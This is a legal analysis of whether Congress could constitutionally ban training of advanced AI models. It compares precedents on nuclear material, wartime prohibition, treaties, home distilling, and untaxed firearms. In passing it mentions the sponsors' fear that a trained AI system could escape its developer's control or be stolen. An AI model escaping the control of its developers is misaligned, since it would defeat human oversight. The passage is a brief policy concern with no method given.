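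When Congress was considering allowing private plants in 1954, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was concerned about what would justify federal health and safety rules once the federal monopoly ended. Congress adopted findings, now in 42 U.S.C. 2012, that drew on several federal powers. It found that the development and control of atomic energy were "vital to the common defense and security" and that processing and using nuclear material "affect interstate and foreign commerce." Other findings concerned federal property and spending. Since 1964, when Congress dropped the findings on property, the licensing rules have rested mainly on commerce and defence.

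One of the remaining findings could be useful in an AI bill. Congress declared that the need to protect against "possible interstate damage" from nuclear plants "places the operation of those facilities in interstate commerce." An accident at a reactor could spread radioactive material into other states, so Congress treated the reactor as part of interstate commerce even if its owner sold all the electricity locally.

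After *Morrison*, a court would not have to accept this just because Congress declared it. But physical damage that crosses a state line is a much more direct effect than the lost productivity the government cited in *Lopez*. The Supreme Court upheld federal rules for strip mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) and agreed that Congress may regulate activities that cause pollution or other environmental hazards affecting more than one state.

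For AI, this argument fits the computer break-ins the sponsors cite better than it fits every catastrophe superintelligence might cause. A leaking reactor is already operating, whereas a training run usually does no damage while it is under way. The government would have to argue that the run creates a system that could escape or be stolen before any regulator saw it.

### What the courts have decided

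The best-known cases on the Atomic Energy Act concerned weapons tests, liability for accidents and the powers of the states. None was an appeal by someone prosecuted for making fissile material.

In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1958), the chemist Linus Pauling and others sued to stop the government from testing nuclear weapons, because they feared the fallout. A federal trial court in Washington dismissed the case because they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The court also accepted the Act as a valid use of the war power. But the plaintiffs objected to what the government did with its own bombs, so the case did not test whether Congress could stop a private company from producing plutonium.

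*Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) concerned a 1957 amendment to the Act that limited total compensation for a single nuclear accident to $560 million. People who lived near two planned power plants argued that the limit violated the Due Process Clause. The Supreme Court upheld the limit as a rational way to encourage private companies to build reactors. The plaintiffs objected that Congress had protected the industry too generously, but they did not dispute its power to regulate the industry.

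*Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) offers only indirect support for Congress's power to regulate nuclear safety. California had banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and two utilities argued that federal law overrode the ban. The Supreme Court held that Congress had taken over nearly the whole field of nuclear safety but had left states free to decide whether nuclear power made economic sense. It upheld the ban because it accepted that California's motive was economic. Federal safety rules could override state law only if Congress had the power to make them, but nobody had asked the Court to decide whether it did.

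The government's most useful support may be Justice Stevens's footnote in *Raich*, which lists a criminal statute on nuclear material among federal bans, although that statute's validity was not in dispute.

### Why nobody had much reason to sue

A company that wanted to contest the 1946 ban would have faced several obstacles unrelated to the Constitution, so the lack of a direct challenge does not show that the ban's constitutionality was beyond doubt.

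The government had created the industry by paying for its laboratories, plants and research, and members of Congress relied on this when they decided how much weight to give private rights. Miller's *A Law Is Passed* (1948) recounts Senator Eugene Millikin's defense of the Act's strict limits on patents. He concluded that they served the public interest in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense" (quoted in Atomic Insights, *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*). The Act took away very little that private companies already had, and it promised compensation for what it took.

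There was also no private nuclear industry to object. The firms able to build one were running federal plants under contract, and a lawsuit would have set them against their only customer for that work. When they later wanted their own reactors, they asked Congress for a new law, which it passed in 1954.

The Act also restricted information about producing fissionable material. A contractor could not give employees access to this information until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated them. An outsider would have had trouble learning how to build a plant, let alone proving in open court that it could run one safely. In the *Progressive* case, the government later used the same restrictions to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb.

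Leading AI developers are in almost the opposite position. They have spent their investors' money, they already own the chips and the models, and much of the basic training method is public. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop work they are now doing, and they would have the money and the motive to sue on the first day. The history of the Atomic Energy Act therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI ban would also go unchallenged.

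### Wartime prohibition and the war power

Article I gives Congress the powers to declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy. Lawyers call these powers, together with the Necessary and Proper Clause, the war power. A production ban under the war power does not need a link to interstate commerce, so the old rule that manufacture was not commerce did not prevent one. Congress used the war power to ban alcohol production while that rule was still in force.

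The War-Time Prohibition Act became law on November 21, 1918, ten days after the armistice. From May 1919 it barred the use of grain and other foods to make beer and wine for drinking, and from the end of June it barred the sale of liquor for drinking. Both bans were to last until the war had formally ended and the armed forces had demobilised. Congress said it wanted to conserve manpower and make the production of arms, ships, food and clothing more efficient.

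In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the company's argument that World War I was over in every practical sense and that Congress was using it as an excuse. Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out that the Senate had not ratified a peace treaty and that the government still controlled the railways. He wrote that the war power includes dealing with the problems a war leaves behind. He agreed that Congress has no general police power, but held that a law within one of its actual powers is not invalid just because it looks like a police measure.

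The brewer Jacob Ruppert lost a closer case in January 1920. Congress had extended the wartime ban to any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol, and Ruppert made beer with 2.75%, which the Court assumed was not intoxicating. In *Ruppert v. Caffey*, the Court upheld the extension five to four. Brandeis reasoned that officials could not enforce a ban on strong beer if every brewer could claim that its beer was weak. The dissenters thought that a power to ban intoxicating drink in wartime did not include a power to ban harmless drink to make enforcement easier.

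*Ruppert* is a useful precedent for any ban that has to cover activities well short of dangerous. If Congress could ban superintelligence under the war power, it could probably also ban some training runs that would not produce it, because regulators cannot be sure in advance what a run will produce.

*Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948) extended the war power further into peacetime. A Cleveland landlord raised rents by 40% to 60% in 1947, in defiance of a federal rent law. Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the trial court held that the war power no longer supported the law. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent, holding that Congress could still use the war power to address a housing shortage the war had caused. Builders had put up few homes during the fighting, and millions of veterans had then come back.

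But Justice William Douglas warned in *Woods* that a war can affect the economy for years, and that if Congress could use the war power to address all of those effects, that power would swallow up Congress's other powers. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but called the war power dangerous, because Congress tends to use it in haste and in a patriotic mood. The Court had also said in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) that an emergency rent law could become invalid once the emergency ended.

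### Whether defence could support an AI ban in peacetime

The 1946 Act is a weaker precedent for peacetime than it looks because Congress passed it while the United States was still formally at war with Germany and Japan, five months before Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities. The 1954 Act is more helpful because both wars had formally ended by then and fighting in Korea had stopped the year before, although Congress was also claiming the commerce power by that time.

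Congress can prepare for war in peacetime, including by building things for defence. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld a federal dam in Alabama partly as a defence project, because it could power the production of nitrates for explosives. Congress had authorised the project in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. The Court did not consider whether the government may also forbid everyone else to build such things.

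Congress could make a serious national defence argument for a ban on training if it aimed the ban at military dangers. It could find that private models able to help design weapons of mass destruction would help hostile states and terrorists, who could steal the weights or simply use the models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act already singles out that ability. Judges usually defer to Congress and the president on such threats. Keeping these models from enemies is close to the purpose of the controls on plutonium.

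The permanent ban on superintelligence goes well beyond this. Its sponsors worry mainly that a private company will lose control of its own system, which would be a disaster but not an attack. If any sufficiently large disaster counted as a matter of defence, Congress could use the war power to regulate pandemics, chemical plants and much else, and the limit that Douglas tried to preserve in *Woods* would disappear. The sponsors' summaries also contain no plan to reserve superintelligence for the government. The government can reply that wartime prohibition did not reserve beer for the Army either, but Congress passed that ban to deal with an actual war, so it does little to justify a permanent ban in peacetime.

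A court would therefore probably not uphold the whole bill under the war power alone. The 1954 Act's findings suggest a safer approach, in which Congress could rely on the commerce power for the ban as a whole and add detailed findings on defence. Those defence findings might matter most for laboratories whose models have no commercial use.

### Treaties as a source of power

A treaty can sometimes let Congress do what it could not otherwise do. In 1913 Congress passed a statute protecting migratory birds, but two federal trial courts held that it lacked the power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new statute to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the new statute.

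The Supreme Court upheld the statute by seven votes to two in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). The Constitution lets the president make treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass a statute to carry it out, even on a subject outside its other powers. He stressed that the birds crossed borders and that no state could protect them alone. Under *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Congress still cannot use a treaty to override individual rights.

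Congress has already used this approach for nuclear material. The statute that Stevens cited in *Raich*, 18 U.S.C. § 831, comes from a 1982 law that implemented an international convention on protecting nuclear material. It covers theft, smuggling and dangerous handling, mostly with sentences of up to 20 years. Prosecutors do not need to prove a link to commerce if the offence took place in the United States.

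The main modern test of *Holland* was the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend, Bond spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a 1998 statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute forbids anyone to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, so it is also a federal ban on production. The government had given up defending the charges under the Commerce Clause, so it had to rely on the treaty power.

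The Supreme Court reversed Bond's conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014) without deciding whether *Holland* was right. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress had not clearly said it meant to make ordinary local assaults federal chemical-weapons crimes. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito agreed with the result but thought the statute did cover Bond and was unconstitutional as applied to her. Scalia, joined by Thomas, would have rejected *Holland*. He thought the Constitution lets Congress help the president make treaties, for instance by paying for negotiators, but gives it no new power to carry out the promises in them. Otherwise, he argued, the president and Senate could enlarge Congress's powers by making a treaty with any willing country. Alito would instead have limited treaties to matters of legitimate international concern.

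Scalia's objection has merit, because the Constitution gives Congress a limited list of powers and foreign governments have no role in amending the Constitution. But under his rule, the United States could make a valid promise to another country and then be unable to keep it without the help of every state. *Holland* remains binding on lower courts.

Without an international agreement, the treaty power does not help justify an AI ban. Sanders and Casar say their bill would make it United States policy to seek agreements and coordinate with allies to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but the power in *Holland* depends on a treaty the United States has already made. In 1964, Congress listed the government's ability to make and enforce agreements on nuclear material among the purposes of federal control. Control was therefore useful for diplomacy, but Congress still relied on its existing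 powers to impose it.

A treaty would considerably strengthen the government's position. If the United States and China each promised to prohibit training runs above a fixed size on their own territory, a statute banning those runs would do exactly what the treaty required, and the government would not have to prove that a university's unsold model affected commerce. Congress could avoid the problem in *Bond* by naming training in the statute. The treaty's subject would also probably meet Alito's test, since no country can protect itself from superintelligence by banning it only at home.

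A treaty that committed countries only to managing the risks of AI would support a total ban less strongly than one that required a ban. Congress could rely fully on *Holland* only if two-thirds of the Senate approved the agreement. Presidents often make agreements with the approval of simple majorities in both houses, but those agreements are usually thought to rest on powers that Congress already has. If a president later withdrew from the treaty, a ban that depended on it could also lose its constitutional basis. Congress could guard against that, and against a decision overruling *Holland*, by including findings on interstate commerce from the start.

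## The home-distilling ban and untaxed firearms

Congress can often regulate the same conduct under more than one of its powers, and a ban that courts would uphold under one may fail under another. The federal ban on distilling liquor at home is a current example. Under *Raich*, the government could probably have defended the ban as a regulation of the national liquor market, but it now defends it only as a way to collect a tax. In April 2026 one federal appeals court accepted that defence and another rejected it, and the Supreme Court will decide which was right.

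### The 1868 ban

Congress raised money for the Civil War by taxing spirits. National Law Review (2026) reports that the rate rose from 20 cents a proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol) in 1862 to $2 in January 1865. By then the tax exceeded the market price of the liquor. In 1867 a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits escaped the tax.

In 1866 Congress banned stills in dwelling houses and some other places. It revised the ban in 1868, in an act that also cut the tax on spirits to 50 cents a proof gallon. The current version covers homes, any connected shed, yard or enclosure, boats, and most premises where another business operates. Using a still in one of these places carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can also seize the offender's house. The tax is now $13.50 a proof gallon, but offering to pay it is not a defence.

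The government says Congress was trying to stop tax evasion. The Justice Department's petition to the Supreme Court quotes an 1866 Treasury report that "great numbers of small stills" were hidden in city garrets and cellars and used to make rum from molasses. A witness told the House committee about a still in the cellar of a house.

The Buckeye Institute's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed for John Ream, an Ohio brewpub owner, gives a different account. It argues that the committee's 280-page report mostly describes large commercial distillers who found it cheaper to bribe officials than to pay the tax. Two inspectors testified that they had never found an illegal still hidden in a house. A Massachusetts congressman proposed the home ban without explaining it, and Congress adopted it without recorded debate.

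This evidence shows that some people hid stills at home, but not that they caused much of the lost revenue. Whether that is enough to justify the ban depends on how closely a court examines Congress's reasons.

### The Fifth Circuit strikes down the ban

Scott McNutt legally makes fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house and wants to make drinkable spirits at home. In 2014 the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, part of the Treasury, warned him by letter that this would be a crime. He sued in December 2023 with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which had more than 1,300 members. A trial judge in Texas, Mark Pittman, ruled in 2024 that Congress had no power to pass the ban on home distilling.

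The Fifth Circuit agreed on April 10, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Edith Jones, who had argued against the machine-gun ban in *Kirk*. She began with the power to tax, which lets Congress demand money, whereas the home-distilling ban requires no payment. In *NFIB*, Chief Justice Roberts had written that a tax leaves people free to do the taxed thing if they pay, a choice home distillers do not have.

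Jones then considered the Necessary and Proper Clause. Under *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a law must be "plainly adapted" to carrying out one of Congress's listed powers. The spirits tax applies as soon as a spirit exists, so Jones concluded that the ban reduces revenue by preventing the production of spirits that could be taxed. She thought the government could instead license home stills and punish owners who did not pay the tax, as it does with commercial distillers.

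She also held that the ban was not "proper", because it took over the states' general power to regulate local conduct. She reasoned that if Congress could ban an activity at home because it might conceal something taxable, it could ban home businesses or even remote work.

### The Sixth Circuit upholds it

Eleven days later, in *Ream v. Department of the Treasury*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional*, Judge Raymond Kethledge agreed that the ban was not itself a tax, but he held that it was a necessary and proper way to collect one.

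Kethledge relied on *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902). A tobacco company had put prize coupons in its packages, although federal law allowed only tobacco in a taxed package. The Supreme Court upheld that law and said Congress may make any rule for manufacturing taxed goods that is "not in itself unreasonable." Kethledge thought the home-distilling ban easily met this test, because a still is easier to hide in a house than in a registered distillery and Americans had evaded liquor taxes since the country's founding.

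He also answered the claim that the ban loses revenue, arguing that people who cannot distil at home may buy commercial spirits instead, and that a commercial distiller is more likely to pay the tax. This explains the ban's effects better than Jones did, because she counted the spirits people would not make at home but left out the taxed spirits they might buy instead. Still, the ban gains little revenue from a hobbyist such as Ream, who says he would register his still and pay the tax.

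Kethledge tried to limit the decision by calling it "factbound" and saying that it would not let Congress tax bread and then ban home baking. The Buckeye Institute goes too far in replying that the court cited no facts about the ban's purpose, since Kethledge relied on the testimony to the House committee. But the testimony contains little about how much tax home distillers evaded.

The Justice Department argues that Jones's reasoning would also defeat ordinary registration rules, because some people will stop distilling if they have to register. It says the ban merely directs distilling to places that officers can inspect. But the Treasury bureau told the plaintiffs' lawyer that it would not consider a permit to make spirits for personal consumption anywhere, so moving the still would not help a hobbyist.

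Both sides also rely on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869). Congress had banned the sale of lamp oils mixed with naphtha, and the government argued that the ban supported a tax on other lamp oils. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as too remote. Jones thought the distilling ban was similar. The Justice Department has the better reading, because the banned oil in *Dewitt* was untaxed, and the Court expressly distinguished the rules for distilling, which applied to a taxed product.

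### What the Supreme Court has agreed to decide

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The question presented is whether the ban on producing spirits in particular places, including homes, is "necessary and proper" for carrying out Congress's power to lay and collect taxes.

The question omits the Commerce Clause. Pittman had rejected the government's commerce argument in 2024, and the government did not appeal that part of his decision. Jones therefore treated the argument as forfeited and did not consider it. The government continued to rely on *Raich* in the Ohio case, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the ban without ruling on that argument. By August 2026 the department was telling the Supreme Court that it no longer made a commerce argument in either case.

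Ream had asked the justices to strike down the ban and to overrule or narrow *Raich*. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) argues that the *Raich* question does not warrant review because neither lower court in his case addressed it. It asks the Court to take *McNutt* and hold Ream's petition. Townhall's *The Supreme Court Will Review Reconstruction-Era Ban on Home Distilleries* (2026) reports that the Court has done so. The justices are therefore unlikely to decide whether *Raich* was right, although they may interpret the Necessary and Proper Clause in a way that affects it.

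In its petition, the government argues that a law is valid if it is useful for collecting a tax, and that judges should defer to Congress's view that better enforcement would bring in more money than the ban would lose. It also stresses that Congress had tried for years to collect the tax before it restricted where people could distil.

On November 25, the Supreme Court gave the challengers in *Department of Justice v. McNutt* (2026) until January 13, 2027 to file their main brief. As of late November, the docket listed no main brief from the government and no argument date. Townhall expects a decision by early July 2027.

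Until then, the law differs by region. The Fifth Circuit's order protects only the plaintiffs, including the association's members, but its decision binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

### The commerce argument the government dropped

Somin (2026) points out in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries* that the ruling matters less than it might because the court did not consider the Commerce Clause. Pittman is the only judge in either case to have ruled on that question, and his reasoning would be a problem for a ban on AI training if other courts adopted it.

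Pittman assumed that home distilling, taken as a whole, affects interstate commerce, but he also required the ban to serve a comprehensive regulation of the market. Federal law requires permits for alcohol businesses and regulates labels, bulk sales and unfair competition. He did not consider this comprehensive enough, because Congress had not tried to control how much liquor distillers made, as it had with wheat, or to eliminate the market, as it had with marijuana. He added that the ban had no jurisdictional element and was not needed to make the other alcohol rules work.

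This requirement is stricter than *Raich*, which did not require a market regulation to set production levels or abolish the market before Congress can regulate home production. Distilling is also plainly economic activity under *Raich*. An appeals court that followed *Raich* would probably have reversed Pittman if the government had asked it to.

A court using Pittman's test might also find that ordinary AI rules, such as duties to test models or report accidents, are not comprehensive enough to support a ban on training. A law that licensed advanced AI developers and controlled which models they could make would give a ban stronger support.

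### Firearms taxed at zero

*McNutt* concerns a ban on a product that Congress taxes, while *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* concerns rules that Congress left in place after it stopped collecting the associated tax.

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934, when the Supreme Court still treated manufacture as separate from commerce. Attorney General Homer Cummings told Congress that the federal government had no general power over local crime and had to use another power, such as taxation. The Act therefore put a $200 tax on making or transferring machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and required people to register them. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld the Act's tax on dealers, holding that a tax is still a tax even if it discourages the thing taxed. Lower courts have since upheld the registration rules as a way to enforce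 the taxes.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to remove silencers and some short-barrelled guns from the Act through a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The Senate parliamentarian advised that the change did not belong in such a bill. Congress instead cut the tax on these weapons to zero from January 2026 but kept the registration rules. Machine guns still carry the $200 tax.

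On August 5, 2026, a federal trial judge in northern Texas held that the registration rules for the untaxed weapons had lost their constitutional basis. If registration is valid because it helps collect a tax, it is hard to justify once the tax is zero. The ruling also means the judge did not accept the commerce power as a substitute basis, which would have saved the rules. A stay and an appeal followed.

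The appeal goes to the Fifth Circuit, which has ruled on a similar question. After section 922(o) took effect in 1986, the ATF stopped accepting the tax on new machine guns for private owners, and defendants argued that the old registration rules no longer served any tax. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), reasoning that the power to tax still existed even though the ATF was not using it. The government can cite that decision and add that gun dealers and manufacturers still pay an annual tax, which a register might help to enforce. The challengers can answer that the law still imposed the tax at issue in *Ardoin*, whereas Congress has now set the tax to zero.

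The commerce power may be the government's better argument. In *Woods*, the 1948 rent case, the Supreme Court said that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress claims to use. *NFIB* is an even clearer example, because the Court upheld the health-insurance requirement as a tax although Congress had justified it with findings about interstate commerce. A court should therefore be able to use the Commerce Clause to uphold a law written as a tax.

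But the law must still fall within the commerce power. Making and selling silencers is economic activity with a national market, so *Raich* should support federal control of it. The rules on possession are harder to defend, for the same reasons that judges criticised section 922(o). The Act has no findings about commerce and no jurisdictional element, because Congress designed it to collect a tax.

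### Taxing AI training

Congress could try to stop AI training by taxing it heavily, as it did with white-phosphorus matches. Workers who made these matches often developed a disease that destroyed the jaw. In 1912 Congress put a tax of two cents on every hundred matches, which made them too expensive to sell, and American factories stopped making them. Congress used a tax partly because the courts did not yet let it regulate factories under the commerce power.

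Courts can still strike down a tax if it works too much like a punishment. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), the Supreme Court struck down a tax that took 10% of a company's annual profits if it employed children. A company owed the full amount even if it employed one child for one day, but owed nothing if it had not known the child's age. The Court has been more lenient since, and in *United States v. Sanchez* (1950) it upheld a tax of $100 an ounce on some marijuana transfers.

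A tax on each operation above 10^25 would be easier to defend than the one in *Drexel*, because the amount would depend on the size of the training run, not on whether the developer had done something wrong. It could make large runs unprofitable for most companies, but a rich company could pay it and train the model anyway. Under *NFIB*, the government cannot punish someone for a taxed activity once they have properly paid the tax. Congress therefore could not use the taxing power alone to imprison people for developing superintelligence.

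### Naming the commerce power in the text

A ban on AI training should cite the commerce power. Congress could find that companies train advanced models for a national market, that the weights can cross state lines within hours, and that it cannot control the interstate trade in dangerous models if anyone may produce them privately.

Under *Woods*, Congress does not need to include these words, but they would help because a judge would not have to guess how Congress thought the ban related to commerce. They might also make government lawyers less willing to drop the argument. Congress cannot entirely prevent the lawyers from dropping it, since the Justice Department decides which arguments to make in court, and its positions can change between administrations or during a case.

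Congressional findings alone would not be enough to sustain a ban, as *Morrison* showed, so the law itself should regulate a market. A ban covering training, sales and the rental of computing power would look more like market regulation than a ban only on possessing model weights.

Congress should also keep the ban legally separate from any tax or fee. It might charge developers a fee to pay for the department that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create. If the training rules existed only to help collect that fee, a later budget bill could set the fee to zero and put the rules in legal doubt, as happened with silencers. The statute could state that the ban rests on the commerce power and applies whether or not Congress charges a fee.

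### What *McNutt* could change

The Supreme Court could uphold the home-distilling ban on the same narrow ground as the Sixth Circuit, the long history of liquor-tax evasion. Such a ruling would give almost no support to a ban on AI training, because the United States has no tax on training and therefore no history of people evading one.

A broader ruling for the government would apply *Felsenheld*'s lenient test to rules for making any taxed product. Congress could then tax large training runs and require developers to conduct them only in registered data centres open to inspectors. The ruling would help the licensing part of a bill but would not support a complete ban, because the government could not claim to be protecting a tax on something that nobody may lawfully make. A generous reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause would also help the government argue that it must control private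 training to regulate the AI market.

If the Court strikes down the ban, it could hold only that Congress may not use the taxing power to ban the activity it taxes. That ruling would not affect *Raich*, the drug laws or the commerce-based defence of the machine-gun ban, and Congress could re-enact the home-distilling ban under the commerce power. Many state bans would also remain. Pennsylvania, for instance, lets people make up to 200 gallons each of beer and wine a year at home but has no such exemption for spirits, according to National Law Review. States have no comparable set of bans on AI training, so losing a federal training ban would leave a larger gap.

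The most damaging ruling for other production bans would adopt Jones's broader reasoning about the Necessary and Proper Clause. She rejected the view that the Court's recent cases require only a rational connection between a law and a federal power, and she treated intrusion on the states as a separate reason to strike a law down. Scalia's opinion in *Raich* relied on the same clause to explain why Congress may ban home-grown marijuana. If the justices required stronger proof that a ban on local activity is needed, challengers would use the decision against the drug laws and section 922(o), even though *McNutt* is formally a tax case.

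Among AI developers, such a ruling would mainly help a university that never sold its model, because the government would need evidence, not just a plausible theory, that regulating sales and transfers was not enough.

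## Whether the reasoning that saved these bans covers AI training

Courts have upheld federal bans on production for several reasons, and more of those reasons apply to some bans than to others. The table compares the four bans on the features judges have treated as important.

| Feature | New machine guns | Schedule I drugs | Fissile material | Home distilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power relied on | Commerce | Commerce | Defence and federal ownership at first; now mainly commerce and defence | Taxation |
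| Findings in the statute | None on machine guns and commerce | On local production, without figures | On defence, and since 1954 on commerce | None; a House committee reported on tax evasion |
| Jurisdictional element | None | None | None for the material; one for weapons | None |
| Market when Congress acted | Legal trade in registered guns, and an illegal trade | Large illegal trade | No private market in 1946 | Large trade in taxed and untaxed spirits |
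| Lawful exceptions | Governments; guns lawfully owned before May 19, 1986 | Registered production for approved research | Licensed production | Authorised distilleries on other premises |
| Highest court to rule on the ban itself | Federal appeals courts, which upheld it | Supreme Court, which upheld it for home-grown marijuana | No court appears to have ruled | Federal appeals courts, which disagree; Supreme Court review is pending |

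Only the drug ban has survived a Commerce Clause challenge in the Supreme Court, and it did so without a jurisdictional element. The drugs already had a large market, Congress had made findings on local production, and the ban was part of a licensing system. Appeals courts have upheld the machine-gun ban even though Congress made no findings on commerce, so findings help but are not essential.

All four bans allow some producers to operate. Even the home-distilling ban lets commercial distillers make spirits elsewhere, though it has no exception for personal or family use, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor*. The permanent ban on superintelligence would apply to everyone, at least according to its sponsors' summary.

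### The argument for a training ban

A government lawyer could combine the precedents into an argument with three premises:

1. Congress may ban local production if it is economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce when taken as a whole, or if exempting it would undercut a larger regulation of an interstate market.
2. Training an advanced AI model is production of this kind.
3. Congress may regulate production by banning it.

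If all of these are true, Congress may ban the training even when the developer never sells the model.

The rule about local production is current law under *Raich*, and the home-distilling case is unlikely to change it directly.

The Justice Department has made an argument in the home-distilling case that a developer could later quote against a ban on AI training. According to KSAT's *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (2026), the department said that Congress restricted home stills only after long experience with tax evasion, so a ruling for the government would not justify laws on other conduct without such a history. Congress has no comparable experience with private AI training. But the department was describing a limit on the power to tax. *Raich* did not require Congress to try milder rules first, so the lack of history is a weak objection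 to a ban under the commerce power.

### Training as economic activity

*Raich* defined economic activity as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities. Training produces something that companies sell and uses a great deal that they buy, a connection to the market that Diane Monson's six marijuana plants lacked. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about seven million hours of H100 chip time if the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the chips would cost $14 million to $21 million, not counting engineers' pay.

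A developer that rents or buys chips takes them from other customers and affects their price, much as Filburn affected the price of wheat by not buying any. This is a better argument than that the chips once crossed a state line. Judge Kozinski rejected that kind of argument in the first *Stewart* decision because almost everything people own has travelled in commerce.

The Supreme Court has not limited commerce to physical goods, which would weaken a developer's objection that a file of numbers is not a commodity. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), it held that Congress could regulate insurance sold across state lines, although an insurance policy is only a promise. Selling access to a model over the internet is at least as commercial as selling insurance.

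AI models are less interchangeable than drugs, which weakens the comparison. Stevens relied on the difficulty of telling home-grown marijuana from the rest. An inspector who tests two AI models can usually tell them apart, so Congress could not simply copy its finding that local and interstate drugs "cannot be differentiated." But models compete for the same customers. A company that trains its own model to write software has less reason to pay for access to someone else's, and *Wickard* treated that kind of substitution as an effect on commerce.

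### A product that does not exist yet

Nobody has made superintelligence, so it has no market, and a judge cannot add up the effects of making it. By contrast, Filburn grew wheat that competed with other farmers' wheat, and Americans were spending billions of dollars on marijuana when the Court heard *Raich*.

The government's best answer is that Sanders and Casar's bill would regulate development, which companies already do at great expense. The bill would also punish attempts to violate the ban, so a company could break the law even if its attempt failed. On this view, the relevant market is the existing one for advanced models and the chips used to train them.

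The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 made it a crime to manufacture a gun that metal detectors could not find, though federal officials knew of no such gun on the market. Congress evidently did not think it had to wait for a market to form before banning manufacture. The Act is weaker evidence of what courts would accept, because a ban on guns fits easily within an older system of firearms regulation.

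Much would depend on how a court described the activity. The training of advanced models as a whole has an obvious effect on commerce, but if the court considered only the making of superintelligence, the government would have to rely on predictions of its effect. The government would probably win under current law, because *Raich* mostly lets Congress choose the class of activities and rational-basis review allows reasonable predictions. The temporary pause avoids the problem because companies already sell models above its threshold.

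### The White House on AI development

The Trump administration opposes most new AI regulation, but its description of AI development supports federal power over it. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress dated March 20, 2026, argues that states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications."

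The sentence matters because it covers development as well as sales. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal law can override state law only if it rests on one of Congress's own powers and regulates private parties. A statute that gave companies a right to train models free of state rules would therefore be a federal regulation of training. The administration would find it hard to defend that statute and then argue that Congress has no power over training.

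The framework's description would not bind a court. The framework is not a law, Congress has made no such finding, and *Morrison* shows that even Congress cannot establish a link to commerce merely by declaring it. The White House also gives no evidence in the framework for its claim. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the December 2025 executive order that led to the framework expressed concern that differing state laws could affect interstate commerce, but a training ban would have to be justified by the effects of training itself.

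The same document is also awkward for the bill's sponsors because in it the White House tells Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. Such a body would provide much of the market regulation that makes the ban easier to defend.

### The regulation around the ban

The United States has no general federal licensing system for AI developers. If Congress passed a one-sentence law against training certain models, the government could not argue that exempting a particular laboratory would undercut a larger regulation. It would have to show that the training was itself economic activity. The machine-gun ban is also short, but Congress added it to a decades-old system of taxes, registration rules and dealer licences.

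The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create its own system, which Wilkins (2026) describes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* as in effect a permit process for work on advanced AI. Developers would have to give the head of the new department complete access to their computers and buildings, including data centres. Within that system, the ban on superintelligence would resemble Schedule I of the drug law, the strictest tier of a scheme that licenses less dangerous products.

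A laboratory could undermine the system without selling anything, because one stolen or leaked copy of a model's weights could supply every customer in the country. A patient who passed on her home-grown marijuana could supply only a few people, so Scalia's remark that such marijuana was always an instant from the interstate market applies even more strongly to weights. Congress could ban the transfer of weights, but after a leak the police could not expect to recover every copy. This is the best reason for Congress to act at the training stage.

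The argument is weaker during the pause, because the ban on training advanced models would begin at once, before the department had any staff or rules. If a company sued on the first day, a court would probably still consider the whole statute as Congress wrote it, since *Raich* examined the design of the drug law rather than how well officials carried it out. But if Congress refused to fund the department for years, the company could fairly say that there was no larger regulation for its training to undercut.

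O'Connor objected in *Raich* that Congress should not escape *Lopez* by legislating more broadly. That objection would apply to a bill that combined a training ban with a licensing system. The majority did not accept it, but a future Court might ask whether the licensing rules would work without the ban.

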